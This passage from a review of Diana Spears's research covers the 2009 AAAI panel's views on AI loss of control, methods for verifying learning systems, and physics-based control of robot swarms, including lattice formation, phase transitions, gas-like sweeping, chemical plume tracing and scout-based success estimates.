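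In their interim account that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported overall scepticism about large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. One group on the panel suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The chairs contrasted their situation with that of the biologists in 1975, who had faced rapid advances and a recent moratorium on research. They wrote that AI scientists in 2009 openly described progress in their field as somewhat disappointing.

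The chairs reported that, despite this scepticism, panel members agreed on the value of more work on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", to reduce unexpected outcomes. This fairly describes what Gordon had been doing since 1998. The chairs also compared some existing research on controlling autonomous systems with Asimov's laws, without naming anyone. Some members wanted a clearer definition of an intelligence explosion, so that researchers could study how likely it was.

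For more immediate problems, the panel recommended systems that could explain their reasoning and uncertainty, and smoother handovers between machines and people. It also advised preparing for malicious software that could learn, before criminals used it, and discussed who should be liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake.

Horvitz and Selman did not attribute views to individual members, so their account doesn't show what Spears argued at Asilomar or whether she shared the general scepticism. No other public statement by Spears on the loss of control of AI has been found. Her curriculum vitae lists interviews with National Public Radio in 2003 and with *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in 2008. The second was probably for Ingebretsen (2008), in *In the News*, whose first story is about what swarms of small robots can do that one large robot can't.

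### Later ways of holding learners to rules

The clearest evidence that anyone built on "Asimovian Adaptive Agents" is that Spears's own collaborators, Kuter and colleagues and Rebguns and colleagues, cite it as earlier work on safe planning. Other researchers with the same aim have since found further ways to check or restrict systems that learn, but that doesn't show that they got the aim from Spears.

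One advance is in handling chance. A probabilistic model checker, like the one in the 2026 work on plans written by a language model, can test a property such as

$$P_{\le 0.001}\,[\Diamond\, p],$$

which means that the probability of $p$ ever happening is at most one in a thousand. Gordon's checks rejected a plan if $p$ was possible at all. For a robot whose wheels sometimes slip, there may be no useful plan that is completely free of risk, and a limit on the risk is then the most that anyone can guarantee. The guarantee is only as good as the probabilities in the model. Someone has to estimate them, and they may change as the wheels wear.

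Control researchers have also combined supervisors with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. If a supervisor removes the forbidden actions before the program chooses, the program can change its strategy any number of times without being checked again. In 2000, only certain kinds of change could be made without another check. Using a supervisor this way requires an accurate model of the system's behavior, and it is much harder when the supervisor cannot fully observe the system's state.

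Planners based on language models are harder to verify after learning. Researchers have trained such planners on robot tasks, using an automatic checker to reward plans that obey formal safety rules. The trained planners followed the rules more consistently across several kinds of task, but this doesn't guarantee that the next plan will be safe. Gordon's fast tests worked because a learning step altered one known part of a small automaton. A training step on a language model adjusts a huge number of internal values at once, and nobody can tell from these values which actions have become possible. A checker can still examine each finished plan before a robot carries it out, as GILA's checker did, but it will catch only the dangers its rules describe.

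## How did Spears and colleagues control swarms of robots?

William Spears and Gordon developed artificial physics, later also called physicomimetics, for swarms of several hundred cheap robots that can sense only their nearest neighbours. Gordon's combined plans don't suit such swarms because they grow exponentially with the number of agents, and a supervisor doesn't because it has to keep track of the whole team. In artificial physics, each robot moves as if simulated physical forces acted on it. Spears and Gordon hoped that engineers could then use ordinary physics to calculate in advance what the group would do.

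The work began with a Navy application in which a plane would drop a canister of micro-air vehicles, aircraft less than six inches long. The vehicles would spread out into a hexagonal grid and work together as one large radar antenna. Aircraft that small can carry only simple sensors and very little computing power.

### A formation without a leader

William Spears and Gordon, in *Using Artificial Physics to Control Agents* (1999), gave every robot the same force law:

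$$F = \frac{G\, m_i m_j}{r^2}$$

Here $F$ is the strength of the force between robots $i$ and $j$, $m_i$ and $m_j$ are their masses (all set to 1), $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant that the designer chooses. Unlike real gravity, which only attracts, this force repels two robots that are closer than a chosen spacing $R$, attracts them between $R$ and $1.5R$, and is zero beyond that. Each robot adds up the forces from the neighbours it can sense and adjusts its velocity accordingly. Simulated friction gradually brings the swarm to rest.

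In the simulations, $R$ was 50 and $G$ was 1,200. Two robots 40 units apart repel with a force of $1200/40^2 = 0.75$, and two robots 60 units apart attract with a force of 0.33, so either pair ends up about 50 apart. A third robot that can sense both of them settles 50 units from each, which makes an equilateral triangle. Six such triangles fit around one robot, so as more robots join, they form a hexagonal lattice, although no robot has any information about hexagons. The next-nearest robots in the lattice are $\sqrt{3}R$, or about 87 units, away. They are outside the sensing range of 75, so they do not disturb the spacing.

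William Spears and Gordon started 200 simulated robots in a tight bunch, and within 1,000 time steps the robots had formed a good lattice with a flaw near the middle. Over 40 runs, the average error in the lattice's orientation was 5.6 degrees, compared with about 15 for a random arrangement.

Square lattices were harder because the diagonal of a square is longer than its side, and a robot cannot tell which of the two separates it from a neighbour. Spears and colleagues solved this by labelling half the robots "up" and half "down" and making robots with the same label keep $\sqrt{2}$ times as far apart as robots with different labels. The swarm then formed good patches of squares, but the patches did not line up with one another. When crowded robots could occasionally switch labels and move away to fill gaps, the average error fell from 12.8 degrees to 4.9.

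### The sudden break-up of clusters

William Spears and Gordon were surprised that several robots often settled at the same point of the hexagonal lattice, forming clusters of about 2.5 robots on average. This made the formation sturdier, since a cluster could lose a robot without leaving a hole. They then lowered $G$ steadily and expected the clusters to shrink in proportion, but the clusters stayed much the same size until $G$ reached about 700. By 600, they had all broken up into single robots. The change resembled a phase transition, such as a solid melting.

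Gordon-Spears and William Spears (2003), in *Analysis of a Phase Transition in a Physics-Based Multiagent System*, derived a formula for the point at which this happens. Suppose that two robots share the centre of a hexagon. Because they are so close together, they repel with the largest force the designer allows, $F_{\max}$. If one of them starts to slip out between two of the outer robots, the two ahead push it back and the two behind pull it back. Each of these four acts with a force of $G/R^p$, where $p$ is the power of the distance in the force law (2 in the version above). They act at 30 degrees to the robot's path, so only $\sqrt{3}/2$ of each force counts, which makes $2\sqrt{3}\,G/R^p$ in total. The cluster breaks up when this total falls below $F_{\max}$, so the critical value of $G$ is

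$$G_t = \frac{F_{\max} R^p}{2\sqrt{3}}.$$

With $R = 50$, $p = 2$ and $F_{\max} = 1$, the formula gives 722. William Spears, Diana Spears and colleagues (2004), in *Distributed, Physics-Based Control of Swarms of Vehicles*, measured 687 in simulation, about 5 per cent less. In tests with other settings, the predictions ranged from 36 to 289,000 and were all within 6 per cent of the simulated values.

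An engineer can use the same formula for swarms of different sizes, because each robot responds only to those nearby and the formula does not include the number of robots. Setting $G$ a little below $G_t$ produces a loose swarm that flows around obstacles like a liquid, while a value of about 1.8 times $G_t$ produces the best rigid lattice with clusters. Much higher values pack the robots into fewer, larger clusters. For example, 200 robots formed 29 clusters when $G$ was 1,200 but only 7 when it was 4,800.

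The four authors link this work to safety. They remark that groups of interacting agents are notoriously hard to predict, and that it is disconcerting when a group behaves strangely and nobody can explain why. In this case they had seen an unexpected jump, explained it, and could tell a designer how to avoid it.

### Seven real robots

William Spears and colleagues also built seven small robots from inexpensive kits. Each ran the same program and found its neighbours by scanning with infrared sensors. The team set the spacing at 23 inches and used the theory to choose a $G$ of 270. From random starting positions, the robots formed a hexagon ten times in a row, with gaps of 20.5 to 26 inches between neighbours. In a second set of ten runs, they formed the hexagon and then moved together towards the light from a window. They were slow because each scan took about 22 seconds. They needed about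 seven rounds of scanning and moving to form the hexagon, and 13 rounds to travel one foot.

These runs show that the force law works with cheap, inaccurate sensors. They are weaker evidence about large swarms, since a single hexagon has no distant parts that could fail to line up. The robots could also turn on the spot, which an aircraft cannot do, and the simulations left out collisions and how any particular vehicle moves. Apker (2012), a researcher at the Naval Research Laboratory, where artificial physics began, argued that treating robots as points that can move in any direction had led to unrealistic expectations. When later simulations limited how sharply the robots could turn, the lattices got worse.

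In the preface to *Physicomimetics*, William and Diana Spears recommend their approach partly because they consider physics "the most predictive science". As Apker's criticism shows, the predictions apply to a swarm only if its robots move roughly as the simulated particles do. The book covers more than twelve years of work, including a project with small robotic boats that the team tested in Florida's waters.

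### Repairing a damaged formation

A lattice held together by local forces can survive the loss of many robots. When William Spears and colleagues removed 50 of 99 simulated robots at random, the rest kept a smaller lattice intact. The swarm also recovered from weak gusts of wind, but a strong gust could leave a lasting dent in the outline because no robot could sense the overall shape.

Gordon and William Spears had worked on this problem in 1999 with Oleg Sokolsky and Insup Lee of the University of Pennsylvania. Their paper, *Distributed Spatial Control and Global Monitoring of Mobile Agents*, added a central observer, which could be the plane that dropped the swarm. The observer cannot see the formation, so it relies on alerts from the robots. With a spacing of 50 units, a robot sends an alert if a neighbour is between 12.5 and 37.5 units away, or between 62.5 and 75. A neighbour closer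 than 12.5 units counts as part of the same cluster.

The number of alerts normally falls as the lattice forms. The observer averages this number over the last three time intervals and raises an alarm if the average jumps by more than 15 per cent plus 100 alerts. It then "steers" the swarm by broadcasting a command to stop repelling for three intervals. The robots draw together, and when repulsion resumes they spread out again into a new lattice.

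To test this, the team simulated an explosion beside a lattice of 150 robots and measured the largest perfect hexagon that remained. Over ten runs, each side of this hexagon was on average 1.8 lattice points shorter after the blast than before it, but only 0.6 shorter after steering. Some of the recovery might have happened without steering, and a comparison with damaged swarms left alone for the same time would have shown how much. The team reports that the dent usually persisted without help.

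The monitor serves the same purpose as reverification, but it examines only what the robots are doing, so it raises the alarm after the damage has occurred. But nobody has to foresee the explosion or include it in a model. The team acknowledged that the rule was fairly weak, since robots could keep the permitted distances without forming a hexagonal lattice.

### Swarms that behave like a gas

A lattice is a poor formation for searching a city street or a long corridor. If it meets an obstacle the size of a building, some robots go left and others right, lose sight of one another and fail to regroup, so no robot searches the area behind the building. A gas would expand to fill that space. In *Two Formal Gas Models For Multi-Agent Sweeping and Obstacle Avoidance*, Kerr, Spears and colleagues simulated two kinds of swarm that expand in the same way.

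In the first kind, the robots only repel one another, while a constant force pulls them towards the far end of the corridor. The second kind uses kinetic theory, which describes a gas as particles that collide at random. The robots calculate imaginary collisions with random results, and imaginary moving walls drag them forward. An enemy would struggle to predict any one robot's next move, but an engineer can still calculate averages for the whole swarm.

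Both kinds covered the area behind obstacles much better than a lattice did. The repelling robots could not enter narrow gaps between obstacles, because forces from both sides kept them out. The colliding robots usually took longer to get past the obstacles, and some could bounce backwards and had nothing to turn them round.

Kerr and colleagues compared several predictions with their simulations. One concerned the average speed of repelling robots that start in a tight bunch and fly apart. Let $V$ be the energy stored by the repulsion between two robots. A swarm of $N$ robots has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, and all the stored energy turns into motion as the swarm expands. For robots of mass 1, this gives

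$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,V = \frac{N}{2}\,\langle v^2\rangle, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \langle v\rangle \approx \sqrt{V(N-1)},$$

where $\langle v\rangle$ is the average speed and $\langle v^2\rangle$ is the average of the squared speeds. In simulations with 100 robots, the prediction was less than 6 per cent out. Most of the error comes from the last step, which treats all the robots as equally fast. For the colliding robots, a different formula predicted the average speed to within 10 per cent.

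Predictions of how evenly the robots would spread out were less accurate, with errors of up to 20 per cent. These tests included no obstacles, so the team could predict how a swarm moves through open space but not how well it would search a cluttered corridor. They had not yet tried either method on real robots.

### Tracing a chemical to its source

Diana Spears also used fluid physics to find the source of a toxic gas. *Agent-Based Chemical Plume Tracing Using Fluid Dynamics*, by Zarzhitsky, Spears and colleagues, begins with the weaknesses of the two most popular strategies. A robot can head for higher concentrations of the gas, but this may lead it to a corner of a room where gas has collected. The concentration also levels off near a peak, so the robot has little to guide it there. The robot can instead travel upwind, but in a large eddy it may go round in circles.

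Their own method, fluxotaxis, uses concentration and wind together. Multiplying the density of the chemical, $\rho$, by the wind velocity, $\mathbf{V}$, gives the mass flux, the rate at which the chemical flows through a unit of area. The robots then estimate the divergence of the flux,

$$\nabla\cdot(\rho\mathbf{V}),$$

which is the amount flowing out of a small region minus the amount flowing in. Suppose that the wind speed is 3 and the density is 2 on the upwind side of a region and 4 on the downwind side. Then 6 units flow in and 12 flow out, a net outflow of 6, as one would expect if the region contains a leak. In a corner where gas collects, more flows in than out, and the divergence is negative however high the concentration. A positive value is not conclusive, since a cloud that is merely thinning out also has a net outflow.

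The robots travel in a lattice, which also serves as a grid for these measurements. Each robot compares its readings with its neighbours' and heads where the net outflow increases fastest. The forces between the robots hold the lattice together, so the whole group moves the way most of its members are pulling.

Zarzhitsky and colleagues proved that the method moves robots in the right direction in several simplified cases where the robots and the gas are confined to a line. In one simulation, the robots started at a point where gas was collecting and its concentration was highest. Robots following the concentration would have stayed there, but the team's robots moved away. The team described the method as "not foolproof" and had not yet extended it to eddies.

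Spears, Thayer and Zarzhitsky (2009), in *Foundations of swarm robotic chemical plume tracing from a fluid dynamics perspective*, went further and claimed that the method is guaranteed to point towards a true source and not to be misled by places where gas collects. Zarzhitsky, Spears and Thayer (2010), in *Experimental studies of swarm robotic chemical plume tracing using computational fluid dynamics*, then ran four large sets of simulations, varying factors such as the obstacles and the number of robots. In a variety of plumes and surroundings, fluxotaxis did better than the strategies borrowed from animals.

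There is much less evidence from real robots. The 2009 paper reports only initial indoor experiments, which it describes as promising. Real sensors are a serious test for this method because the robots have to calculate differences between differences, which can turn small errors in the readings into large errors in the result.

### Sending scouts first

An engineer may know too little about the terrain for any of these calculations. In *Using scouts to predict swarm success rate*, Rebguns, Anderson-Sprecher and colleagues (2008), including Diana and William Spears, proposed sending a few expendable robots ahead and counting how many reach the goal. The engineer can then use the fraction that arrive to estimate the chance that enough of the full swarm will get through.

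The simplest calculation treats each robot as an independent trial with the scouts' success rate, $p$. The chance that at least $k$ of $n$ robots arrive is then

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}.$$

If 8 of 10 scouts arrive and the mission needs 70 of 100 robots, taking 80 per cent as the true success rate gives the mission a more than 99 per cent chance of success. That estimate is far too high, because ten scouts are too few to establish the true rate. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely gives only about 69 per cent.

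In *A Theoretical Framework for Estimating Swarm Success Probability Using Scouts*, Rebguns, Spears and colleagues (2010) compared the simple formula with their own Bayesian one in many simulations, using fewer than 20 scouts. The Bayesian formula was accurate and worked well across different environments. When little was known beforehand, treating all success rates as equally likely was a good starting point. Oddly, both formulas usually predicted better when the robots exerted forces on one another, although such forces violate the assumption that the robots succeed or fail independently.

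The method assumes that the surroundings stay the same between the scouts' journey and the swarm's. If a new hazard appears in the meantime, the scouts' success rate may be far higher than the swarm's.
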